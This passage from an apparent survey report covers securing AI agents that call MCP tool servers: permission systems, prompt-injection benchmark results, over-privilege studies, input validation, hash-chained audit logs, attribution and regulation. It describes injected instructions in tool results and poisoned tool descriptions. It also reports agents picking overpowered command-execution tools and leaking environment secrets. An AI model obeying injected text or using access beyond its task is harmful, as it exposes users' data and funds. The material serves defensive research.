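P′ therefore allows nothing that P did not. Any other proposal is an expansion and needs approval, either by a person or through a setting chosen in advance. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, makes this comparison without the language model.

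Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which tool results contain injected instructions. To imitate a careless user, the test automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. With an agent running on GPT-4o, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded without a defence and 1.0% succeeded with Progent. On ASB, another benchmark of injection attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did without Progent, although agents running on some other models completed slightly fewer.

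Most of this protection came from the first list of rules, which the model wrote before reading any untrusted text. With updates switched off, 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the updates the model later proposed were expansions, so asking a person about each one would add little work. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first list and every expansion, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients.

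GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist injection better on their own. Claude Sonnet 4 followed 6.8% of the injected instructions without a defence and 0.5% with Progent, so Progent still prevented most of the successful attacks, although fewer would have succeeded without it. The researchers also excluded two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to choose a different, legitimate hotel. Progent is not meant to stop these attacks because they need only the permissions the task requires.

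*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because hand-written rules are error-prone and malicious text in a tool's result may lead an update to loosen them. Comparing the old and new rules prevents the second problem only if someone rejects the bad expansions. In the tests with automatic approval, rejecting them depended on the language model's own judgement. Attacks aimed at the update step raised the attack success rate only slightly.

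*Beyond OAuth* describes a similar system, PAuth, which works out the exact operations a user's request implies, including their arguments. On AgentDojo and in a separate deployment of the agent OpenClaw, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. The tasks were clearly worded, so these results give little evidence of how PAuth would handle requests like "deal with this morning's letter". Surapani and colleagues caution that dividing a request into permitted operations can be ambiguous.

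Strict limits on each call have drawbacks. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) derived permissions from reference examples of each task and found that they could block legitimate variation in the arguments. If the reference example contains "Leeds" and the agent enters "Leeds, West Yorkshire", a rule that requires an exact match rejects a correct address. Permissions for single calls also could not detect sensitive content in an ordinary argument sent to an approved destination. For example, an agent with permission to write to customer 4182 could include another customer's details in the letter.

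### Asking the user and confining the server

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the permission scopes that services already have, and treats scopes that cover more tools as more sensitive. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers the planned calls and asks the user to approve any that are missing. It holds the user's credentials itself, so the agent never sees them.

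Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. When language models chose the permissions instead of MiniScope, commercial models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open-source models 20–34%. MiniScope added no more than 7% to the running time, but the burden on users may be greater. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate was between 18% and 60%, depending on the type of user. Zhu and colleagues warn that constant approval requests lead to decision fatigue, and a tired user may approve a harmful request. MiniScope also limits permissions only at the level of the scope. Once a user has approved changes to customer records, it does not prevent an injected change to a different customer's record.

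*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) restricts the tool server instead of the agent. Each MCP server declares what it needs to do on its host machine, such as read files or use the network. The user then approves specific folders and web addresses, and AgentBound runs the server in an isolated container that blocks everything else. For example, an address-lookup server could contact the postal service's website but not read the user's documents.

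AgentBound, which runs servers in a container with limited permissions, was tested on fourteen malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped the attacks of eight servers, failed to stop those of five, and blocked only some of the several attacks combined in the remaining one. It blocked attempts to read forbidden files or contact unapproved addresses. It did not stop a poisoned tool description from redirecting cryptocurrency transfers, because the transfers went through a permitted connection. It also failed to stop a database attack on a server that needed access to its database. The container added less than half a second to server startup and under a millisecond to a typical operation. The results show which kinds of attack AgentBound can stop, but fourteen servers are too few to estimate what proportion it would stop in practice.

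### How much privilege is excessive?

To measure over-privilege, a researcher has to know both what a program can do and what it needs, and most studies establish only one of these. Bühler and colleagues had language models examine the code of 296 popular MCP servers and list the capabilities each one required:

| Capability | Share of servers that need it |
|---|---|
| Outgoing network access | 83.1% |
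| Reading environment variables | 79.6% |
| Reading files | 74.1% |
| Writing files | 49.3% |

Few servers needed to run other programs or use a camera or microphone. An unrestricted server can do all of these things, so most servers have access to more of the machine than they use. The lists of permissions each server needs are fairly reliable. The researchers sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Nearly three quarters never replied, but 17 of the 21 who gave a clear verdict accepted the list as correct. One who objected said that the server only contacted web services and did not need to read files.

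Zhu and colleagues directly compared granted permissions with needed ones and found six real connectors, the components that link assistants to services like Gmail, with more permissions than they needed. This is firm evidence that some commercial products have excess permissions, but it comes from a small set of well-known applications.

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a scanner that looks for risky capabilities in a server's code and descriptions, and can also run the server in a sandbox and monitor what it does. In 491 samples from a benchmark of poisoned tools, the scanner reported 663 risky capabilities, most often writing files, but this count does not show how common such capabilities are on ordinary servers. On nine deliberately vulnerable servers, its code analysis identified the two written in Python and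 missed all seven in JavaScript, while the sandbox runs flagged all nine. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score despite having quite different flaws. The test included no safe servers, so it is unclear how often the scanner would raise a false alarm.

On ToolPrivBench, a benchmark discussed in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), models often pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, and they do so more often after a temporary failure. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) gave an agent running on GPT-5.1 a task that needed only file reading and writing. In four of ten runs, the agent used a tool that can execute any command. Removing that tool prevented this, but the agent then completed six of ten tasks instead of seven, a difference that could easily be chance with so few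 runs.

### Credentials the agent can find

An agent's real permissions include those of every credential it can reach. Suppose the support agent has a tool for running commands, and someone has left the customer database's password in a settings file on the same machine. The agent can then connect directly to the database, even if its token covers only `customers:read`, because the connection bypasses the records server that checks the token's scope.

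Goel tested a version of this by placing secrets in the agent's environment variables. In all ten runs, secrets leaked into the agent's output, logs or network requests. After Goel removed them, none leaked and the agent still completed every task, which shows that it did not need them. The experiment used one model in an artificial setting, so it does not show how often agents leak secrets in real deployments.

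Noyan argues for this kind of prevention because an agent cannot misuse a credential that is absent from its context, however the model reasons. Credentials are harder to remove from tool servers, since many need keys to reach the services behind them. AgentBound gives each server only the environment variables the user has approved for it, so a compromised address-lookup server could read its own key but not the database password.

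## What can input validation stop?

An agent with a valid token and narrow permissions can still send a tool server a harmful argument, such as an address that contains a database command. Input validation can stop arguments that break a rule the server's developer wrote, but not a harmful call that follows every rule.

### From the message to the customer record

When the clerk's call to `update_address` arrives, the records server first checks that the message is a valid request for a tool that exists. Model Context Protocol treats failures at this stage as protocol errors, which a model probably can't fix. It treats wrong values and broken business rules as tool errors, which the model may be able to correct.

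The server then compares the arguments with the tool's input schema, which might be:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "customer_id": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
    "address": { "type": "string", "minLength": 5, "maxLength": 200 }
  },
  "required": ["customer_id", "address"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

This schema accepts 4182 but rejects "Smith", a negative number, a 10,000-character address and any extra argument. Since the July 2026 revision of MCP, schemas can also express conditions, such as requiring `find_customer` to receive either a customer number or a name, but not both. Before this change, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, complex conditions often had to stay in the tool's description or in application code. Moving a condition from the description into the schema lets the server enforce it instead of relying on the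 model to follow it.

A server can publish a schema without enforcing it. In Padilla's automated tests of 414 live servers, 31 appeared to let input bypass the schema and 52 accepted malformed messages. A schema can also be too loose. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that expected a project number inside a web address but required only that the argument be text. The server then used the unchecked value to build a file path.

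File paths need their own check. Suppose the insurer adds an argument called `letter_file` to `update_address`, so that the agent can attach the scanned letter. Without a check, a caller could name a file outside the letters folder, a flaw called path traversal. In Python, the check could be:

```python
folder = Path("/srv/letters").resolve()
scan = (folder / letter_file).resolve()
if not scan.is_relative_to(folder):
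    raise ValueError("File is outside the letters folder")
```

The `resolve()` function converts a path to its canonical form, which is the full location after following any links and steps to a parent folder. Because different paths can lead to the same file, the server must do this before checking whether the path is inside the allowed folder. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) points out that the check must use the same form of the path as the operation that follows. Anthropic's tool server for Git, a program that tracks versions of code, did not properly enforce its folder limit until a fix in December 2025.

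Web addresses need a similar check. A server that fetches any address a caller supplies may contact private systems on its own network, a flaw called server-side request forgery. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a document converter whose developer tried to fix this flaw by rejecting private addresses, but callers could still bypass the check. Allowing only approved sites is stricter. The developer of another server took this approach after Padilla found the same type of flaw there.

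The records server can now write to the database. If it pasted the new address into the text of a database command, part of the address could act as a command itself, which is called SQL injection. A parameterised query keeps the command and the values separate:

```sql
UPDATE customers SET address = ? WHERE customer_id = ?
```

The database fills the question-mark placeholders with the two arguments and treats them only as data. The server doesn't have to identify dangerous characters, so it can store "5 St John's Road" with its apostrophe.

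Some tools run other programs. Command injection occurs when an argument changes which command the server runs. To prevent it, He and colleagues advise developers to use library functions, or to pass arguments directly to the program without going through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The called program may still read an argument as one of its own options, a flaw that Anthropic's Git server had, so a server should also restrict the values it passes on.

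Finally, the server applies business rules. Customer 4182 must exist, and the insurer might forbid address changes on a closed policy. Another rule might let clerks change only their own branch's records. To apply that rule, the server must take the clerk's identity from the verified token, because if `update_address` had a `clerk_id` argument, the model could enter any clerk's number. MCP also requires servers to rate-limit tool calls, and a separate limit for each clerk depends on the same identity.

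| Check | Question about the clerk's call | Does the server need to know the caller? |
|---|---|---|
| Message structure | Is this a valid request for an existing tool? | No |
| Schema | Is the customer number a positive whole number? | No |
| File path | Is the scanned letter in the letters folder? | Only if callers have separate folders |
| Query or command | Will the database treat the address as data? | No |
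| General business rule | Does customer 4182 have an open policy? | No |
| Caller's rights | May clerk 27 change customer 4182? | Yes |

A server without authentication can therefore still prevent SQL injection, but it cannot enforce the branch rule.

### Why a trusted user is not enough

The clerk is a trusted employee, but the model writes the arguments sent to the records server after reading the policyholder's letter. Anyone who can write to the insurer may therefore be able to influence those arguments through prompt injection. Kennedy (2026) warns in *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure* that a server relying on the model to send only safe arguments will eventually receive an unsafe one.

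Many developers have relied on the model to produce valid arguments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *MCPGuard* that servers typically pass model-generated arguments directly to the underlying tools, and that some skip strict validation for flexibility or speed.

Models stop some harmful tool arguments. In tests by Sun and colleagues, agents often rewrote a suspicious argument into a harmless one before calling the tool. But the researchers' software kept varying its requests and eventually confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws by producing a visible effect through an agent. An attacker who meets a remote server's authentication requirements can also skip the model and send the server a call directly.

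### How common are the flaws?

He et al. searched the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and found 24 that affected MCP software up to February 2026. Seven were command injection, five were path traversal and four allowed a caller to run code remotely in some other way. The researchers traced 18 of the 24 to weak input validation. Only 11 were in tool servers, and the rest were in clients and development kits.

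Shi, Fu and colleagues looked only at servers and added flaws from developers' issue reports. Of the 53 flaws they studied, 27 were command injection and nine were path traversal. Both studies drew on public records up to the same month, so many of their cases probably overlap. Neither can show what share of servers is vulnerable, because both started from known flaws.

Other researchers searched for flaws across large numbers of servers. Sun and colleagues analysed source code and then tried to trigger each suspected flaw through an agent. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, had AI agents review source code and checked a sample of the results by hand. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, ran automated scanners on the code of popular Python servers. Padilla sent test calls to live servers.

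| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 code repositories | 106 confirmed flaws |
| Oliveira and Fiser | 2,287 AI-generated alerts from about 19,000 repositories | 93 confirmed flaws |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | Alerts for command or SQL injection on 38 servers, path or resource-address manipulation on 24, and request forgery on 29 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python repositories with more than 100 stars on GitHub | Path traversal alerts in 82 repositories |

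The results differ so much mainly because the studies counted different things. Sun and colleagues confirmed 106 flaws, which affect at most 0.3% of the repositories they searched. That count is a minimum because their software looked only for command injection, path traversal and request forgery. It could not find SQL injection, which made up 26% of the flaws Oliveira and Fiser confirmed, more than any other type.

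The software found flaws in 120 of 130 servers known to be vulnerable and raised no false alarms on 130 safe ones. However, only 63 of the vulnerable servers came from earlier public records. The other 67 seem to come from the software's own discoveries, 67 of which had received catalogue entries, so the test probably overstates how many flaws it can find.

Oliveira and Fiser estimate that 3.1–8.6% of repositories contain an exploitable flaw. They got their central figure of about 770 repositories by multiplying 19,000 repositories by 4.1%, but 4.1% is the share of sampled alerts that proved real. Applying it to the roughly 15,000 alerts from which they drew the sample gives about 610 flaws, which would be in fewer repositories than that because one repository can contain several. But the AI agents may have missed or discarded real flaws, so the total could be higher.

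Alerts are much weaker evidence than confirmed flaws. Kumar and colleagues found at least one alert in 86% of repositories but did not test whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses. Padilla confirmed 68 flaws by hand across all categories but did not measure how often each automated test was wrong. The confirmed flaws suggest that at least a few repositories in a thousand, and perhaps a few in a hundred, have an exploitable flaw of these types.

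*MCP CVEs Q1 2026* gives a much higher figure that is widely circulated, stating that 82% of 2,614 MCP implementations were vulnerable to path traversal. The number comes from the 2025 Dependency Management Report by Endor Labs, a software security company. Kennedy, who writes for the company, restates the original finding as 82% using file operations "prone to Path Traversal". Any server that opens files uses such operations, even if it checks every path correctly, so the figure shows how many servers need a path check rather than how many lack one.

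### Fixed rules and language filters

The checks on `update_address` are deterministic, meaning the same call against the same records always gets the same result. Developers can test them with unit tests, which run a check on a fixed input and compare the result with the expected one. The insurer's tests could confirm that the server stores "5 St John's Road" unchanged and rejects a Leeds clerk's attempt to edit a Bristol record.

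Unit tests cover only the cases someone thought of. Shi, Fu and colleagues examined 41 repaired flaws and found that four were still exploitable. The repairs were also large, averaging about 204 changed lines across three or four files.

A language filter is meant to recognise malicious text instead of applying a fixed rule to each argument. This is harder because harmless and harmful text can look alike. A policyholder who has moved might write "please ignore my previous address", which resembles the opening of many prompt injections. Padilla's scanner searches tool descriptions for 47 known injection phrases, but it reports a match only if there is other evidence.

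Wang and colleagues describe MCP-Guard, a three-stage filter from a separate project. It first looks for known patterns, then passes the text to a neural network trained on examples of attacks. A language model helps decide the uncertain cases. Developers can measure such a filter's accuracy on a set of examples, but they cannot list in advance every wording it will miss.

Shi, Fu and colleagues tried to make the agent's own model more careful. Their system, SPELLSMITH, adds security warnings to tool descriptions and asks the model to reconsider each call before sending it. They tested it on an agent running GPT-4o, with 792 prompts designed to exploit known flaws:

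| Defence | Prompts that succeeded at least once |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9% |
| Warnings about the identified risk | 9.1% |
| Reconsidering each call | 3.2% |
| Both | 0.13% |

With both defences, only one of the 792 prompts succeeded. Warnings about the wrong type of flaw reduced the success rate to 12.8%, compared with 28.4% for a general warning, so much of the benefit did not depend on identifying the risk correctly. The study measured only successful attacks, so it does not show how many legitimate calls the more cautious model would refuse. SPELLSMITH also leaves the flaw in the server, where a caller using a different agent can still exploit it, whereas a parameterised query removes the flaw for every caller.

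### When a valid call is the wrong call

If the agent enters 4128 instead of 4182, the call can still pass every check, because clerk 27 is allowed to change either record. Sun and colleagues note that MCP standardises the format of calls but does not enforce conditions on their meaning.

A more specific rule can catch some of these mistakes. If `update_address` also required the customer's surname, the server could reject the update when the surname and customer number did not match. This works if the agent takes the surname from the letter, but not if it first looks up customer 4128 and copies the surname from that record.

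The surname rule, like a policy limit on arguments, would not help if injected text replaced 12 Mill Lane with another real address. The insurer could write to the customer's old address and wait a week before making the change. This would give the customer time to object, but it would also delay every legitimate address change.

Validation can do even less for tools with a very broad purpose. Padilla counted 687 tools, across 640 live servers, that offered system command execution without authentication. If a tool exists to run any command, a destructive command is valid input. The developer would have to replace such a tool with narrower ones before validation could have much effect.

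### Checking what comes back

Tool results, like arguments, need checking because they may contain text from someone the user does not trust. MCP requires servers to sanitise their outputs and recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model. A tool can publish an output schema for this purpose, but only 234 of the 1,856 tools that Shi, Fu and colleagues examined had one.

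An output schema for `find_customer` could require a number, a name and an address, and reject results with unexpected fields. If the record also has a notes field, the schema can limit its length but has to allow ordinary sentences, so an injected instruction written as an ordinary sentence could still pass.

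## What makes an audit log useful as evidence?

Suppose customer 4182 complains in the spring that no post has arrived since December. The agent may have misread the policyholder's letter, injected text may have changed the address, or someone may have used a stolen token. An audit log can help the insurer find out which of these happened, but only if it contains the right details and nobody has altered them.

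### A record of one address change

The records server could write this entry for the clerk's request:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T11:42:07Z",
  "person": "clerk-27",
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "delegation": ["clerk-27", "support-agent"],
  "task": "T-881",
  "scopes": ["customers:read", "customers:update"],
  "tool": "update_address",
  "arguments": {
    "customer_id": 4182,
    "address": "hmac:7c1e09b4"
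  },
  "decision": "allowed by branch rule, version 3",
  "result": "success"
}
```

The server takes the person, agent and scopes from the verified token. It can log the tool, arguments, decision and result because it handled the call. The task number refers to the clerk's original request, which only the host has. The insurer would have to build its host to send this number with each call, and the server could not check that the number was correct.

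The log stores a value computed from the new address with HMAC, the keyed function that macaroons use, instead of the address itself. An investigator who has the key can check whether "12 Mill Lane, Leeds" produces the same value, but someone who steals only the log cannot read the address.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists similar fields and adds the sensitivity of the data. It also reports advice to record each event when it happens instead of reconstructing the record at the end of a workflow. Within a single call, if the server writes to the log only after changing the address, a crash between the two steps leaves a change with no record. A safer server writes one entry before the change and another with the result. The example combines these two entries.

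If a field were missing, the insurer would lose the answer to a question:

| Missing field | Question the insurer could no longer answer |
|---|---|
| Time | Was the token still valid, and was clerk 27 at work? |
| Person | On whose behalf did the agent act? |
| Agent | Which program made the call? |
| Delegation chain | Did the clerk's authority pass through another agent? |
| Task | Which request led to this call? |
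| Scopes | Did the token permit the change, or did the server fail to check? |
| Tool | Did the agent change the address or only look it up? |
| Arguments | Whose address changed, and to what? |
| Decision | Which rule did the server apply, if any? |
| Result | Did the change take effect? |

Another system's log may fill some of these gaps. For example, the login system may have recorded which scopes it granted. But if no surviving record has the answer, having many other entries does not help. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim undecidable when a record needed to settle it is missing.

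Published designs leave out some of these fields. Zhao notes that the seven minimum audit fields in a draft internet standard for agent authorization include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect. A log with only those fields would show that the support agent called `update_address`, but not for which customer. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes an audit log for programs that connect to MCP servers. Its list of events covers accepted and refused servers and refused tool calls, but not permitted ones. It would record a blocked attempt to use `export_customers` but not the change to customer 4182's address.

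### How a hash chain reveals an edit

An employee who wanted to hide a mistake could edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by including the hash of each record in the next one. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorizes agents' tool calls, the hash of record *n* is

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, rₙ)

Here *rₙ* is the content of the record, written in a standard format so that the same content always produces the same hash. The first record has no predecessor, so the chain needs a fixed starting value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS".

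To verify the log, a program starts at the first record and recomputes every hash:

```python
previous = "GENESIS"
for n, row in enumerate(rows, start=1):
    if row.number != n:
        raise ValueError("Missing record")
    if row.previous != previous:
        raise ValueError("Broken link")
    if row.hash != compute_hash(previous, n, row.content):
        raise ValueError("Altered record")
    previous = row.hash
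```

Suppose the log has three records. Real SHA-256 hashes have 64 characters, so the table uses invented four-character values:

| Number | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clerk 27, `find_customer`, 4182 | GENESIS | a41f |
| 2 | Clerk 27, `update_address`, 4182 | a41f | 7be2 |
| 3 | Clerk 31, `find_customer`, 5010 | 7be2 | c093 |

Clerk 27 gets access to the log and changes the name in record 2 to clerk 31. When the program recomputes the hash of record 2, it gets e15d instead of 7be2 and reports an altered record. If the clerk also replaces the stored hash with e15d, record 2 passes, but record 3 still stores 7be2 as the previous hash, so the program reports a broken link.

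The clerk could correct record 3 as well and recompute its hash, which would become 52a8. The chain would then be consistent, so the program would find no error. To detect this, the insurer needs a copy of the original final hash, c093, stored where the clerk cannot change it. The copy would also reveal the deletion of record 3, which the program would miss because the remaining two records form a valid chain.

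*aiAuthZ* lets operators copy the latest hash to locked storage or to a transparency log, which only allows entries to be added. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) puts hashes on a blockchain instead. Who controls the copy matters more than which technology is used. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that anyone relying on a log controlled by its operator still has to trust the operator. If the insurer might want to rewrite the record of customer 4182's address, an outside auditor should hold the copy. Copying the hash more often also helps, because someone who controls the log can still rewrite everything added since the last copy.

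### Missing and false records

A hash chain protects records after the server has written them, but it does not show that the server recorded every event. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. If the support agent finds the database password and connects directly, the records server never receives a call, and its hash chain remains valid.

*HANSARD* (2026) proposes a design for investigating groups of agents in which separate programs observe each agent's tool calls, messages and other actions, and number the log entries for each channel. If someone removes entry 58, the jump from 57 to 59 reveals the omission. This works only for channels that the programs observe, so a direct database connection would need its own observer.

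Records can also be false from the start. *AuditWeave* (2026), another hash-chained log, assumes that the program writing the events records them accurately. An attacker who took control of the records server could attribute the address change to clerk 31, and the false entry would pass every hash check.

The best remedy for both problems is a second record from a system that the first one does not control. At the insurer, this could be the customer database's own log, which an investigator would compare with the first. A database change without a matching tool call suggests that someone bypassed the records server, while a reported change missing from the database log suggests a false entry or a failed call. The database log could currently confirm that an address changed but not for which clerk, because it records only the records server's account. The server would need to pass a shared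 identifier with each change so that the insurer could match the entries. The comparison would still reveal nothing if an attacker controlled both systems and made their records agree.

Zhao illustrates this method with an invented case, in which a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Before looking at any records, the auditor makes the statement precise. For every email with an attachment sent outside the firm in March, a person must have approved the recipient and the attachment beforehand. The auditor then compares the agent's log with those of the authorization server and the mail gateway:

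| Email | What the records contain | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | The authorization server recorded an approval, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient four seconds later | Met the policy |
| tx-23 | The agent recorded a confirmation in its chat window, but the authorization server's complete log has no approval | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's entry names no approval, and the authorization server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |

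One email, tx-23, is enough to disprove the firm's claim. To prove it, the auditor would need evidence that the gateway's log included every email and that each one had an approval. A single well-documented exception would also refute most statements an insurer might make about its agents, such as "no agent changes an address without a clerk's request". A log without exceptions supports such a statement only if the log is complete.

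### The attribution gap

The insurer may trace the complaint about customer 4182 to a log entry that is complete and genuine but does not identify a person. This would happen if the correspondence agent made the change with a token that identified only the agent, not the clerk.

Surapani and colleagues describe an "attribution gap," in which calls carry valid credentials but nobody can trace them to a task that a person authorized. They consider such calls more dangerous than unauthenticated ones because the calls look legitimate. An anonymous log contains even less information, but its weakness is easier to notice.

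The gap can occur even when every agent keeps a log. The agents may use different formats and clocks, which makes it hard to match their entries. An agent in the middle may summarise or omit the clerk's request when it passes on the task. One of the logs may also be deleted before anyone investigates. If the correspondence agent's log is deleted after 30 days, the December entries will be gone by the time a complaint about that month arrives in April.

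The most widely cited figure on this problem comes from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes security practices. The survey found that 28% of organisations can reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system across all environments". It was answered online by 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells identity management software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

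The survey's wording does not support the inference by Surapani and colleagues that, if the survey is representative, about three quarters of deployments lack this kind of accountability. They describe the 28% as able to trace actions to "a human sponsor", but tracing an action to another system also counted, so the share that can always identify a person may be below 28%. However, the 28% also excludes organisations that can trace their agents in most environments but not all. Respondents judged their own organisations, and nobody tested whether they could trace a particular action. The survey is reasonable evidence that many security professionals see a problem, but it does not measure how many agent actions are untraceable.

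### Telling the person from the agent

One way to close the attribution gap is to run every call under a person's name. Salesforce does this on the MCP servers it hosts. According to its *Security Best Practices*, each tool call has the permissions of the user who authorized the connection, and audit trails attribute the action to that user. The servers do not accept service accounts, which are accounts for programs instead of people.

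If the insurer used these servers, the log would trace the address change to clerk 27. But an audit trail that records only the user's name wouldn't show whether the clerk or the agent entered the new address. Salesforce's API logs mark calls made through these servers with the category `SALESFORCE_HOSTED_MCP`, so an investigator can filter for that value to separate them from changes the clerk made in the ordinary interface.

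The category identifies only the route a call took, and the insurer needs to know more than that. Salesforce says the logs contain the operations, the data accessed and the times, but does not mention the request that led to a call or whether the clerk approved it. An agent that controlled the clerk's browser would not use the MCP servers, so its actions could look like the clerk's own. If injected text caused the change, clerk 27 might appear responsible in the log for something the clerk never saw.

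*Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, linked to the person or system operating them. It warns that running agents under a user's account makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, because the agent can act without the user's full understanding or consent. Salesforce's approach uses OAuth, so it avoids the worst version of this, in which users give agents their passwords. A log with separate fields for the clerk and the agent would still be better evidence than one with the clerk's name and a category.

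In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations could not clearly tell human activity from agent activity. Aembit, another identity company, commissioned the survey and has a similar commercial interest in the result.

### What a signature proves

Clerk 27 might deny having asked for the change. Non-repudiation means that a party cannot credibly deny authorizing or performing an action. Established cryptography can prove that someone with a particular private key signed a message, which Surapani and colleagues call key-holder non-repudiation. They distinguish this from intent non-repudiation, which would prove that a person understood and wanted the specific result, and which nobody has a reliable way to provide.

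The only signature in the insurer's system is the login system's, on the access token. The clerk signs nothing, and a copy of a bearer token in the log does not prove who sent the call.

Surapani and colleagues describe a stronger method, the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which records the person's authorization at the start of a session. Each agent then adds a signed entry when it passes on the task. Anyone with the right public key can check the chain later without contacting the insurer. The chain could prove that the support agent's key signed the request for customer 4182 and that clerk 27 gave the initial authorization, but not that the clerk wanted the post to go to 12 Mill Lane, because a language model chose that address after reading the letter.

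More signatures would not solve this. Surapani and colleagues suggest either asking a person to approve important actions or proving formally that an action falls within the original instruction. The insurer could show clerk 27 the exact change, "customer 4182 to 12 Mill Lane, Leeds", and have the login system record approval for that change only. That record would be strong evidence that someone using clerk 27's account approved these exact details. In Zhao's example, email tx-19 had this kind of approval and tx-23 did not.

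However, it would not show that the clerk read them. NIST warns that approval fatigue undermines the accountability that approvals are meant to provide. If clerk 27 approves 200 changes a day at two seconds each, the log contains 200 genuine approvals that are weak evidence of what the clerk intended.

### Privacy

An investigator would like to see everything that influenced a call, including the clerk's sentence, the policyholder's letter, the model's reasoning and the customer's record. Surapani and colleagues warn that a log holding all of this becomes an attractive target for attackers. Anyone who could read it would have much of the customer database, even without permission to use `find_customer`.

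The insurer can encrypt the sensitive parts and give investigators only the entries they need, as *Agent Flight Recorder* does by default. The insurer must also decide how long to keep each record. Deleting an old one would break the hash chain, but keeping it forever could conflict with a customer's right to have personal data erased.

*aiAuthZ* avoids this conflict by computing the chain from hashes of the sensitive content instead of the content itself. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content but keeps its hash, the decision and the outcome. The chain can still be verified, and the system logs the erasure as a new event.

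But a plain hash of an address offers limited privacy, because someone could hash every address in Leeds and look for a match. Without the key, nobody can do this with the HMAC value in the insurer's record. If the insurer later destroyed the key, it could still prove that an agent changed customer 4182's address, but even it could no longer check which address the agent entered. The insurer therefore needs to keep the key for as long as customers might reasonably complain.

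### Legal duties and official guidance

The EU AI Act will require logging for some agents. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help monitor it in use. Surapani and colleagues explain that the Act also requires providers to keep the logs and make them available to authorities.

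These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets 2 December 2027 as the starting date for systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment or education. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

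An agent that only updates addresses is unlikely to be high-risk. Even in the areas Annex III lists, the Act exempts systems that perform narrow procedural tasks and do not materially influence decisions, unless they profile people.

Article 12 also leaves much of the log's content unspecified. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where the log must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. For other high-risk systems, traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose". The article does not mention hash chains, delegation or access tokens. The record for customer 4182 could help a provider comply, but the law does not prescribe it.

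*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that, to comply with Article 12, logs of high-risk work shared between people and AI must show how people delegated tasks and exercised oversight, as well as recording inputs, outputs and tool calls. The additional records would help explain what went wrong in a case like customer 4182's, but the article's general wording does not clearly require them.

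In the United States, NIST is still gathering views. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to link those actions to human authorization. The concept paper poses these only as questions, although Surapani and colleagues describe it as calling for tamper-resistant logs. Logging intent is harder than logging actions, because the model also generates the agent's explanation of its action, and the injected instruction that changed an address could change that explanation too.

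Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has published a summary of them and continues to accept comments. The agency plans to produce a practice guide with example implementations built from commercially available technology.

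## Why is authentication put before the other controls?

Authentication usually comes first in lists of security controls because several other controls depend on its result. Surapani and colleagues apply this reasoning to agents, arguing that if an organisation cannot name, authenticate and revoke an agent as a distinct identity, it cannot determine in later checks whose authority a call is using. The argument is strong for permissions that differ between callers and for logs used to hold someone responsible, but weak for input validation, most of which works the same way for every caller.

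### The gold standard

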